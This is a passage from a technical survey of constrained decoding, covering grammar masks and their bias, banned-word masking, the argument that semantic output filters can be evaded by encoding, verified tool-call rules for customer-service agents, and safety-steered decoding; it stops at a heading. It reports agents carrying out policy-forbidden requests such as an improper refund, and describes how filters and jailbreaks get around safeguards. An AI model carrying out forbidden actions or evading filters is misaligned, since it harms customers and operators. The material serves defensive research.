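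Sequential Monte Carlo writes many drafts, or particles, in parallel and gives each a weight. In its basic form, it multiplies the weight at each step by the ratio of the model's probability for the new token to the decoder's probability of drawing it. If the decoder draws under a mask, this ratio is exactly $Z_t$. A finished draft therefore has the weight $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$, which cancels the divisor in the masking formula. In the five-digit example, about 50 of 100 drafts will be 00000, each with weight 1/16, and the others will have weight 1. Picking one draft in proportion to weight returns 00000 with probability 1/17.

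The light drafts waste computation. Alpay and Kilictas (2026), in *LatticeBridge*, track this with the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \bar{w}_i^2}$$

where $\bar{w}_i$ is the weight of draft $i$ as a share of the total. For 100 equal weights it is 100, and for the 100 drafts above it is about 56. When it drops below half the number of drafts, their program resamples, which mostly means copying heavy drafts and dropping light ones.

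Every draft needs its own pass through the model, so the computation grows with the number of drafts. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) reduces that number by replacing the mask with a guide that combines the constraint's automaton with a hidden Markov model. This is a much simpler statistical model, for which sums over all possible continuations can be computed quickly. On function calls, SQL queries and sentences that had to contain given words, the method needed far fewer drafts than masking did. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a valid output. In a small timing trial by Özgü and colleagues, this approach took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as their own method.

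Loula and colleagues (2025) report in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that their system did better on its tasks because it came closer to the conditioned distribution. This suggests that the distortion harms the model's answers as well as its probabilities, so the extra computation needed to reduce it may be worthwhile.

### Repairs that train in advance

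Özgü and colleagues use the parser's record of where a text stands in the grammar to predict whether the finished text will be valid. Their program, SHIM, is set up once for each grammar and model. The model first writes 1,000 texts without a mask. A parser then replays each text and records its own state, the lexer's state and the next token at every step. Each step is labelled valid or invalid according to the whole text. A small classifier learns to predict this label from the three recorded items, which takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted probability of validity to the logit of each allowed token. The soundness proof still holds because SHIM only reweights tokens that have already passed the mask.

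The simplest full version, a logistic regression, came closer to the conditioned distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 binary-number grammars. It was also slightly faster, taking 2.5 seconds per output instead of 3, probably because it avoided the long detours that masking forces. It did better than masking on three of four SQL queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. The method needs valid examples to learn from, and 1,000 free attempts contain none if the model almost never writes valid text unaided, as with the brackets.

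*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the decoding. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes the model's higher-scoring answers more likely. The model writes several candidates under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask. One score measures how probable the candidate is given the input. The other measures how well the frozen copy could reconstruct the input from the candidate, which penalises generic answers that would fit any input. This training doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. Training on either score alone could leave the model worse than before.

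Tuccio and colleagues tested this with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into written sign-language glosses, classification of scientific papers, and finding names in text. The trained models scored on average 9.8 points higher than the untrained ones, both under a mask and with greedy decoding, and took no more compute to run. However, each task needs its own training run. The method steers the model towards answers that score well, which may be more useful than restoring the original conditioned distribution, but it doesn't restore that distribution.

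### Does a required format make models reason worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to reason inside a JSON structure than in ordinary prose. Many readers blamed constrained decoding. The company dottxt, which develops the masking engine Outlines, replied that the comparison was unfair, and later work suggested that the prompts caused the drop.

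To separate the possible causes, Nguyen and colleagues gave models the same prompt and required the same output format with and without a mask. They used eleven models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the first three columns, the model reasons in prose and then answers in JSON; in the last, it writes both its reasoning and its answer in JSON.

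| Model | Prose first, no mask | Prose first, mask for JSON syntax | Prose first, mask also requires four letters | All in JSON, mask also requires four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 93.3 |

Some models show the effect Tam and colleagues observed, and in Llama3-8B it is dramatic. But the mask didn't cause it, because Llama3-8B got no answers right in the all-JSON format even without a mask. When the prompt and format were the same, the fully masked runs matched or beat the unmasked ones in every comparison. Operators can usually avoid the problem by letting the model reason in prose and masking only the final answer.

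The largest gain from requiring a valid kind of answer was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama3-8B, and all of it came from the four-letter rule. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the mask made it add the missing letter. The rule also gives the decoder the answer's length, which the prompt never stated, so a more explicit prompt might have produced part of the gain.

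Some gains from masking were much larger but less meaningful. On school mathematics problems in JSON, Gemma2-9B's score rose from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unmasked answers had counted as readable, so the gain mostly reflected formatting. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct JSON answer as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers, which a line of ordinary software could have removed.

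### Checkers that reject good programs

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had six models write TypeScript functions with and without a checker that blocks type errors, and ran unit tests to see whether each program worked. The models wrote about 57,000 programs for the HumanEval problem set, and two of them wrote another 47,000 for a second set, MBPP. The models did better without the checker in nearly every setting, typically by 2 to 10 percentage points. At the lowest temperature, where sampling is least random, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the checker and 72.3% with it.

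The checker did not support some ordinary TypeScript features, such as calling a function defined later in the program. Biagiola and colleagues ran it on 4,231 programs that one model had written without constraints, all of which compiled, and it rejected 982 of them (23%).

In one of these programs, the model without the checker calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it at the end. Under the checker, the model can write `is` but not the rest of the name, because no such function exists yet. It completes the word as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, and then defines a helper, `isN`, that nothing calls. The program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens, which rarely happened without the checker.

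Biagiola and colleagues call this incompleteness bias. They tested for it using negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable a text is to the model that wrote it. At the lowest temperature, programs written with masking were significantly less probable than those written without it on 22% of tasks on average, and masked programs that hit a limit were the least probable of all. The smallest model showed no difference on problems it solved both with and without masking.

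A second experiment varied the mask's completeness directly, using TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With a mask that allowed the complete TOML syntax, the share of Gemma-2-2B's outputs that matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B, made almost no syntax errors without the mask, and its share stayed at 62.5%. When the researchers forbade the optional space before each equals sign, the larger model's share fell to 1.9%, and nearly all its attempts ran out of time or tokens. Forbidding comments made no difference.

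The model had learned to write that space, so without it the mask left only continuations to which the model assigned very low probability, even though `port=80` and `port = 80` mean the same thing. Whether a restriction is harmless therefore depends on what the model usually writes as much as on the format.

Further training can bring a model's habits closer to what the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for writing programs that the TypeScript checker accepts. Qwen-2.5-32B's HumanEval score with the checker rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without it. Gemma-2-2B's scores with and without the checker became about equal, but mainly because the programs it wrote without the checker got worse. Strong models may not need this kind of mask. At the lowest temperature, 98.1% of the HumanEval programs Qwen wrote without the checker compiled, compared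 with 90.9% of those it wrote with the checker.

### Where the proof applies

Nguyen and colleagues also use the masking formula to prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy. If the mask allows the right answer, the answer's new probability is its original probability divided by a product of numbers that are at most 1, so it cannot go down. The formula does not describe greedy decoding, which most of their experiments used, but masking cannot change a right answer there either if it allows every token, because each token was already the most probable at its step and remains so.

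The TypeScript results don't contradict the proof, because the proof covers only one correct solution. Most programming problems have many, and the checker blocks some of them. Every correct program that the checker allows becomes at least as probable as before. The probability of each blocked one drops to zero, and what it loses can go to wrong programs that begin the same way. The same thing happened to Mixtral's binary strings. Without the grammar, Mixtral could answer with a string of any length that ended in 1. The grammar blocked most of those answers, and much of their probability went to 00000.

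In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then forbade those two words and allowed synonyms such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Forbidding the words the models were most likely to use lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, even though correct synonyms counted as right. They consider this promising for content filters because most answers were still correct.

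The proof also assumes that the masked and unmasked answers follow the same chain of reasoning, so it applies when only the final answer is masked. Masking the reasoning too can change which argument the model makes, and Nguyen and colleagues say the effect is then indeterminate in general. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", this usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems by 6.6 points.

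### Allowed mass on unfamiliar inputs

An unusual input can shrink the allowed mass, although a sound mask still prevents invalid text. Suppose the shop's software asks the model to record why a customer returned an item, and the mask permits "damaged", "late" and "wrong item". A customer returns a gift because someone else had already given them the same thing. Without the mask, the model would write "duplicate gift", and it gives the three permitted reasons a combined probability of one in a million. If "wrong item" accounts for 90% of that combined probability, the mask raises its probability to 90%. The resulting record is valid but false, and the masked probabilities make the model look fairly confident. Tuccio and colleagues score their candidates without the mask because rescaling hides how improbable a valid text was.

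The decoder can add up the allowed mass from the model's probabilities with very little extra computation, so an operator can log it. The product $Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n$ is a useful summary of each output. Averaged over many outputs sampled under the mask, this product equals $Z$, the share of free outputs that would have been valid, because it cancels the divisor in the masking formula. In the five-digit example, half the outputs have a product of 1/16 and half have a product of 1, so the average is 17/32, which matches $Z$. A falling average means that the inputs are making the model assign more probability to text that the grammar forbids. A small change to the grammar, such as adding "other" to the list of reasons, may fix this.

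The evidence that low allowed mass predicts bad answers is indirect and comes mainly from the improbable programs that Biagiola and colleagues found among the failures. Low mass can also be harmless, for example when the mask only removes a polite sentence that the model would have written before its JSON. High mass doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. If the model confidently writes a refund of $480 for a $48 order, the allowed mass can stay close to 1 at every step.

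## Safety rules written as token constraints: banned words, program checks and tool-call order

A sound mask for refund commands guarantees that every command is well formed, but the shop could still pay refunds that it doesn't owe. To enforce a safety rule with a mask, someone first has to write the rule as a test that a program can run on unfinished text. The simplest such test is a list of banned words, which can miss a great deal. A test can match the safety concern much more closely when the text is a command, because other software carries out commands as written.

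### Banning words

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of banning words by having language models play Taboo. In this party game, a player describes a target word without using a few listed words that would make it easy to guess. The researchers gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A description broke the rules if it contained a listed word, another word with the same root, or the target itself.

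One method sets the mask before the model generates any text. A program reduces each listed word to its stem, the part it shares with its other forms. It then bans every token that begins with the stem or is the beginning of it. For "garden", the ban would cover "gardener" but also "gard" and "ga". Any spelling of the word must start with one of these tokens, so the model cannot assemble it from pieces.

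The mask also blocked many harmless words that start the same way as banned ones. On average, it removed 469 of Gemma's 262,145 tokens per card. One card listed the exclamation "per la miseria", and the program treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as separate banned words. That removed 2,171 tokens, including "larghezza", the Italian for width.

A second method checks each word after the model completes it. A program compares the word's stem with the list of banned words. If they match, the decoder goes back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position and continues from there. The method leaves "larghezza" available, but it takes longer because the model has to rewrite some words. It can also block a harmless word that starts with the same token at the same position.

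The third method steers the hidden state using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here about 65,000, in the hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. For each listed word, the researchers gave Gemma the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the direction that was most active on it at layer 29 of 34. While Gemma described the target, they changed the hidden state at every step:

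$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, d$$

Here $d$ is the average of the directions for the card's listed words, and $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of the hidden state, so longer hidden states get a larger push. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push and is negative when the push is away from $d$. The prompt in this condition did not mention the listed words.

The table shows results for descriptions that Gemma wrote. For the last two columns, the researchers gave a model only the description and checked whether the target's first token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

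| Method | Within the rules | Target in top ten, Gemma guessing | Target in top ten, gpt-oss guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Stems masked in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Both masks stopped Gemma from using any listed word or a relative of one. The remaining failures were descriptions that contained the target, which was not on the list. This happened much more often with gpt-oss. When it wrote without its usual reasoning stage, 17.5% of its masked descriptions contained the target, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed the words. With reasoning, 97.4% of its descriptions followed the rules under the prompt alone, compared with 92.3% and 87.1% under the two masks. Adding the target to the list would have been an easy fix,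 but only if someone had noticed it was missing.

Steering did worst, partly because changing the hidden state still leaves every token possible. It also affected more than the listed words. In the sample that people read, 45% of the steered descriptions slipped out of Italian, compared with 6% of the masked ones. The steered ones slipped mostly into English, French or Spanish, and a list of Italian stems doesn't block their English equivalents.

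### What readers can still work out

Masked descriptions broke the rules less often than prompted ones, yet conveyed the target better by the top-ten measure. Candussio and colleagues suggest that masking pushes the model towards precise paraphrases, while telling it what to avoid makes its descriptions vague.

The measure is crude, however, because many words can share a first token and ten guesses are a lot. Neither guesser ranked the target's first token at the top for any of Gemma's descriptions. Steering ranks above masking when Gemma is the guesser, but below it when gpt-oss is. Both models are also poor at the game. When people wrote careful descriptions, other people guessed 85% of the targets, but Gemma's top ten included only 25% of them.

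Human guesses are therefore better evidence, though there are fewer of them. Eight people read 160 descriptions by the two models and guessed the target from 38% of the masked descriptions, 31% of the steered ones and 23% of the prompted ones. Some of the misses were due to bad descriptions. Of the 160, 25 were inappropriate for the target. For example, the steered Gemma described semolina as a small, hard bump on the skin.

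In Taboo, the model tries to convey an idea, whereas an operator who bans a subject's vocabulary wants to keep the idea out. No one tested whether readers could recover the listed words themselves. Still, the game shows, as Nguyen and colleagues' film-review experiment does, that a model can convey a subject without its most obvious words. Banning those words can therefore fail to keep the subject out.

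Whether a text is harmful also depends on things outside it, so a longer list would not solve the problem. "Take two tablets every four hours" can be safe or dangerous depending on which medicine the user mentioned earlier. A list of staff phone numbers helps a new colleague and may also help a fraudster. A mask that depends only on the output must treat identical outputs identically, so it must either block the good use or allow the bad one. It therefore cannot be both sound and complete with respect to harm, however elaborate its grammar is.

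### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two arguments that filtering by meaning is impossible in general. It distinguishes syntactic rules, such as "contains no slur from this list", from semantic rules, such as "does not explain how to do something illegal". A program can check syntactic rules by searching for a pattern.

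The first argument concerns outputs that are programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no filter can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes idealised machines with unlimited memory and does not strictly apply to real ones. Even under the theorem, a filter can be sound, though not complete, if it blocks every program that the checker cannot prove safe.

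The second argument applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a filter allows text A but blocks text B because of what B means. Some reversible code turns B into A. If the model can write in any code on request and the reader knows how to decode this one, the reader can recover B from A, so the filter should block A too. Since A could be any allowed text, the filter must block everything or nothing.

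The logic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any code without errors. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models make mistakes, though access to software tools makes the assumption more realistic. The second, that the reader has the key to the code, is less plausible, because someone may have devised the code in the proof specifically to pair B with A. If a key turns "good morning" into a page of dangerous instructions, the key already contains those instructions, and the reader learns nothing from the model's output. Glukhov and colleagues note that an attacker usually doesn't know which outputs a filter allows and so has to rely on a general-purpose code. The theorem does not give the rate at which filters fail against such codes, which only experiments can measure.

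The theorem also covers only filters that examine the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result does not apply to a filter that also reads the request, and they do not consider methods that read hidden states. For a mask on strings, the argument shows that checking one output cannot guarantee what every possible reader will learn from it. Someone may also combine harmless answers from separate conversations into something harmful, which a check on each answer would miss.

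Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and limit which data and tools an untrusted person can reach through the model. They are more optimistic about using string rules to protect tools than to control what readers learn.

### Checking what a program will do

Despite Rice's theorem, a checker can prove that particular programs avoid particular errors. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) does this while a model writes C code. Its checker looks for division by zero, variables read before they have a value, and null pointers. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds no usable address, so a program that follows one may crash.

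In one example, a function allocates memory and stores the result of `16 / num` there. The allocation can fail and return a null pointer, and `num` can be zero. Code the model writes later can't undo either error, so a sound mask must block the line unless earlier lines have ruled out both cases, for example by returning from the function when `num` is zero.

AGDecode represents the unfinished program as a tree with holes for the missing parts. Each part of the tree carries facts, such as the type of an expression or the possible values of a variable, and the rules of the language specify how these facts pass from one part to another. AGDecode turns the tree into logical conditions and gives them to a solver, a program that checks whether they can all hold at once. A token is allowed if the holes can be filled without causing any of the three errors. This applies the completability test from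 grammar masking to what the program does.

For instance, CodeLlama-13B, an older open model, began one program with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null. Later it wrote `arr[` to read from the array. When the researchers deleted the `assert` line, the checker blocked the `[`.

The solver sometimes runs out of time. In its conservative mode, AGDecode then blocks the token, which keeps the mask sound but may block valid programs. In its speculative mode, it allows the token and relies on a later check of the whole program so far. Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative mode on 77 programming tasks with a five-second limit per check. Between 21.7% and 25.4% of the checks timed out, depending on the sampling temperature.

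When the solver did finish, it typically rejected a bad token within two milliseconds but took one to two seconds to confirm a good one. Half-written expressions caused most of the timeouts. If the model has written only `i` inside the brackets of an array, the solver has to consider every expression that could begin with that letter. Once the statement is finished, it has only one to check. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly impractical and that checking at the end of each statement may work better.

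A speculative decoder also needs to go back when a later check fails, which the prototype cannot do. The problem was worst when the model began an expression with `*`, the symbol for following a pointer. Almost every such attempt failed because the model then had to use a pointer already shown to be safe, and it could not go back to add the missing test.

Even a perfect solver would enforce only the written rules, so a program can avoid all three errors and still delete the wrong file. AGDecode has no full model of memory, so it cannot guarantee memory safety in general. Maghera and colleagues also warn that people easily make mistakes when they write such specifications by hand.

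### Putting tool calls in order

An agent is a language model that can call software tools, for example to look up an order or pay a refund. The text of a tool call largely determines what happens next, so restricting the text can also restrict the consequences. But a call in the correct format can still be wrong. When Dang and Ermon made every call match its required format on BFCL-Live, a set of function-calling tasks, one model's accuracy rose from 63.9% to 71.5%, which left more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

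Whether a tool call is acceptable often depends on what happened before it. For example, an agent may read a customer's order only after confirming who the customer is. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Developers write the rules in a small language with words such as "before" and "after". The rule for reading an order requires that an earlier call found the customer by email, and that the order exists and belongs to that customer.

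Agent-C translates the rule into logic. Leaving out the check that the order exists, the translation is roughly

$$\forall t:\ \text{tool}_t = \text{read order} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\ \text{tool}_{t'} = \text{find customer} \,\wedge\, \text{output}_{t'} = \text{owner}(\text{order}_t)$$

In words, for every step $t$ at which the agent reads an order, there must be an earlier step $t'$ at which it looked up a customer and found the order's owner. The system keeps a record of all the calls so far, with their inputs and outputs, and handles each new call as follows:

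1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time. Agent-C checks that each argument is of the right type, such as a number or a text, and discards any that is not.
2. When the required arguments are complete, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record and asks a solver, Z3, whether any continuation of the record would satisfy all the rules.
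4. If so, the tool runs. Otherwise, the decoder backs up to the tool's name and the model tries again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a call that does nothing except report an error. The model can read the report and try something else.

Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks for an exchange, and the model immediately proposes to read the order. The record contains no successful customer look-up, and no later call can change that, so the solver finds no valid continuation and the tool doesn't run. In a similar case, a small model using Agent-C then looked up the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

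The third step checks continuations because some rules concern future actions. For example, if the agent must eventually close every file it opens, a record with a file still open doesn't yet violate the rule. Agent-C ends the conversation normally only if no required actions remain, and otherwise ends it with an error.

The proof that the calls follow the rules resembles the one for grammars. A call reaches a tool only after the solver has found a valid continuation, so if the record complied before the call, it still complies afterwards. The call that reports an error cannot break a rule because no rule refers to it. The tool's output cannot break one either, because a rule may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. If Z3 reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call, so the guarantee still holds, though the customer may get less help.

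Backing up within a call requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models do not fully provide. For those models, Agent-C waits for the complete call, checks it and, if necessary, prompts the model again, much like the AWS gateway described earlier but with automatic retries. Prompting again gives the same guarantee as backing up within the call, but is less efficient. On retail tasks, the open model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of tasks within the rules when Agent-C backed up within the call, compared with 36.5% when it prompted again. Backing up also used about 40% fewer output tokens.

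The model may also reply in plain text instead of calling a tool. A required output format can conflict with refusal if it has no valid way to refuse, so a schema should always include one.

### Results in simulated customer service

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which one language model plays a customer and the agent has to help by looking up and changing records. They used its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and added 34 in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Over all 199 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C, and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both figures rose to 100%.

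The next table covers only the ordinary tasks. "Completed" means the agent finished the task and followed the rules. DynaGuard and AgentSpec are earlier safeguards. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether the agent is following a written policy, and AgentSpec checks actions against rules a developer has written.

| Model and safeguard | Retail: followed rules | Retail: completed | Airline: followed rules | Airline: completed |
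|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
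| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C made every model in the table more likely to complete a task, although AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. Part of the improvement comes from how completion is defined, since an agent that solves the customer's problem but skips the identity check gets no credit. With Qwen3-32B, the extra checking raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 seconds without a safeguard to 480.

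The difference was largest when customers asked for something the policy forbade. In the 17 retail tasks of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C, even though its instructions included the policy. In one case, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful request in any of the 34 tasks.

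Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so the scores without a safeguard are out of date. The 100% follows from the proof and should hold for newer models too, but completion rates depend on the model.

However, an agent may still fail to complete its task safely after a safeguard blocks an unsafe action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent safety, including one, also using τ-bench, that tested a safeguard that stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without breaking a safety rule, because the alternatives they tried were also unsafe. The review cautions that this result comes from a single study. Agent-C may do better because it checks every alternative against the same rules and lets the model keep trying, but nobody has compared the two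 systems directly.

### What the 100% rests on

Kamath and colleagues measured compliance from the record of tool calls. The retail policy also forbids the agent to make up information or give subjective recommendations, and that record cannot show whether the agent obeyed. An agent could therefore score 100% and still misinform a customer the way Air Canada's chatbot did.

Some rules about conversation also affect tool calls, such as the policy's requirement that the agent describe any change to an order and get an explicit "yes" before making it. To make this checkable, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. The solver can verify that this call came before the change, but not that the customer agreed. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls the tool, the change still passes the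 check.

The refund rule has a similar gap. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so another rule or the refund tool has to check this.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the facts Agent-C looks up. The tools' developers write the look-up functions, and a wrong answer about who owns an order leads to a wrong decision about who may read it. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the data while the agent is working, but a warehouse might dispatch an order just after Agent-C has confirmed that it is pending. The usual remedy is for the tool to check the order's status again as it makes the change.

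The tools must also behave as the rule writers expected. The solver checks a call's name, arguments and recorded results, but not the tool's code. If a tool for changing an address also resets the payment method, the agent can break the payment policy while following every formal rule. A second refund tool with a different name would need its own rule.

Writing good rules may therefore be the hardest part. In their review, Dantas and colleagues call this step, specification, the bottleneck. On one benchmark they cite, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Models get the syntax right more often, so these errors are easy to overlook. The review rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very low in certainty, so newer models or other languages could give quite different figures.

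Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. With these, Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 100% of the ordinary retail tasks and completed 42.1%, the same results as with the handwritten rules. But the two sets differ on who may read a customer's profile. The handwritten rule requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent has identified. The model-written rule requires only that the agent has identified some customer, so it would let one customer see another's details. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. They tested the model-written rules only on ordinary tasks, where customers have little reason to ask for someone else's profile, and not on their adversarial tasks, which include customers who ask for changes to other people's orders.

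## Decoding steered by a learned safety score

Because a grammar cannot express a ban on insults or on dangerous medical advice, developers usually enforce such rules with a scorer, which is a classifier or a second language model that learns from labelled examples to give any text a number. The decoder then uses this number to change the model's probabilities. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general form:

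$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\, e^{w\,s(v)}$$

$P(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, $s(v)$ is the safety score of the text so far with $v$ added, and $w$ sets how strongly the score affects the result. The symbol $\propto$ means the decoder rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, and their safety scores are −1 and 1. With $w = 1$, the first word drops to 17% and the second rises to 83%.

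This is a soft constraint because the factor is never zero. A decoder can instead discard every token, or every complete answer, that scores below a threshold. That is a hard constraint on the score, but a harmful answer with a good score still gets through. A system can also stop an answer midway. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes a risk score from the hidden states. If the score stays too high for three tokens in a row, a separate language model judges whether to end the answer.

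Like a grammar checker, a scorer that reads unfinished text has to account for how the text might end. For example, "I could kill" could continue harmlessly with "for a coffee". FUDGE (2021) trains a classifier to predict from a partial text whether the finished text will have the desired property. Two other early methods, GeDi and DExperts, use small language models as scorers. GeDi compares how probable a token is in desirable and undesirable text. DExperts favours tokens that are more probable under a model trained on non-toxic text than under one trained on toxic text.

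SafeDecoding (2024) applied the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The tokens that begin a safety warning often remain among the likely candidates even when a jailbreak has made harmful tokens likely, so SafeDecoding raises their probability (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, *SafeInfer*, 2024). In *SafeInfer*'s tests on a set of plainly worded harmful requests, SafeDecoding cut Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 20% to 4.9%.

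### A boundary between toxic and harmless text

Many of these methods run another language model alongside the main one. SASA, which Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, uses the main model's own hidden states instead. The researchers fed the model about two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity and recorded the hidden state at the end of each comment. They then treated the toxic and non-toxic hidden states as two clouds of the same shape, which makes the best boundary between them flat and gives a formula for it:

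$$a = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2), \qquad m(v) = \frac{\langle a,\ g(v) - b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

The vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres of the non-toxic and toxic clouds, $b$ is their midpoint, and $\Sigma$ describes how the clouds spread. The hidden state after adding token $v$ is $g(v)$, and the margin $m(v)$ is the signed distance from that state to the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side. Ko and colleagues call the two sides subspaces, but they are half-spaces in the terms used earlier.

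At each step, SASA computes the margin for every likely next token, turns these margins into shares $\pi(v)$ with a softmax, and adds $\beta\,\pi(v)$ to each token's logit. In one example, the prompt is an angry message that ends "I wish you", and SASA lowers the probability of "die" as the next word from 3% to 0.3%.

Ko and colleagues prove that this adjustment is the best compromise between increasing the expected $\pi$ and staying close to the model's original probabilities, with $\beta$ setting the balance. The proof does not bound how toxic the output can be, because softmax depends only on the differences between margins. If every candidate lies deep on the toxic side, SASA just favours the least toxic one.

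The main test used Llama-2-7B and a set of prompts that often lead models to write toxic text. The model generated 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer from Google, rated each continuation from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent text. RAD is an earlier method that uses the same reweighting formula with a separate reward model.

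| Method | Highest toxicity in 25 tries (average) | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 97.4% | 5.3 |
| RAD | 0.48 | 49.9% | 7.3 |
| SASA | 0.43 | 44.7% | 7.2 |
| SASA plus 403 banned words | 0.18 | – | 19.7 |

SASA's lead over RAD depends on the prompts and the setting. On ordinary prompts with the much older GPT-2 Large, RAD had lower toxicity than SASA at equal fluency (0.11 against 0.19, at a perplexity of about 10). Both did far better than GeDi, which had a toxicity of 0.24 at a perplexity of 60. SASA's clearer advantage is speed. Generating the Llama-2 continuations took 2.9 hours without a scorer, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, though none of these programs was fully optimised.

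The toxicity figures may overstate how well SASA works. The training comments come from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also helped to build Perspective, so SASA's learned boundary and the Perspective scores used to test it probably reflect the same notion of toxicity. That notion covers abusive language more than dangerous content, so both could miss politely worded instructions for poisoning someone.

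### A safety budget for the whole answer

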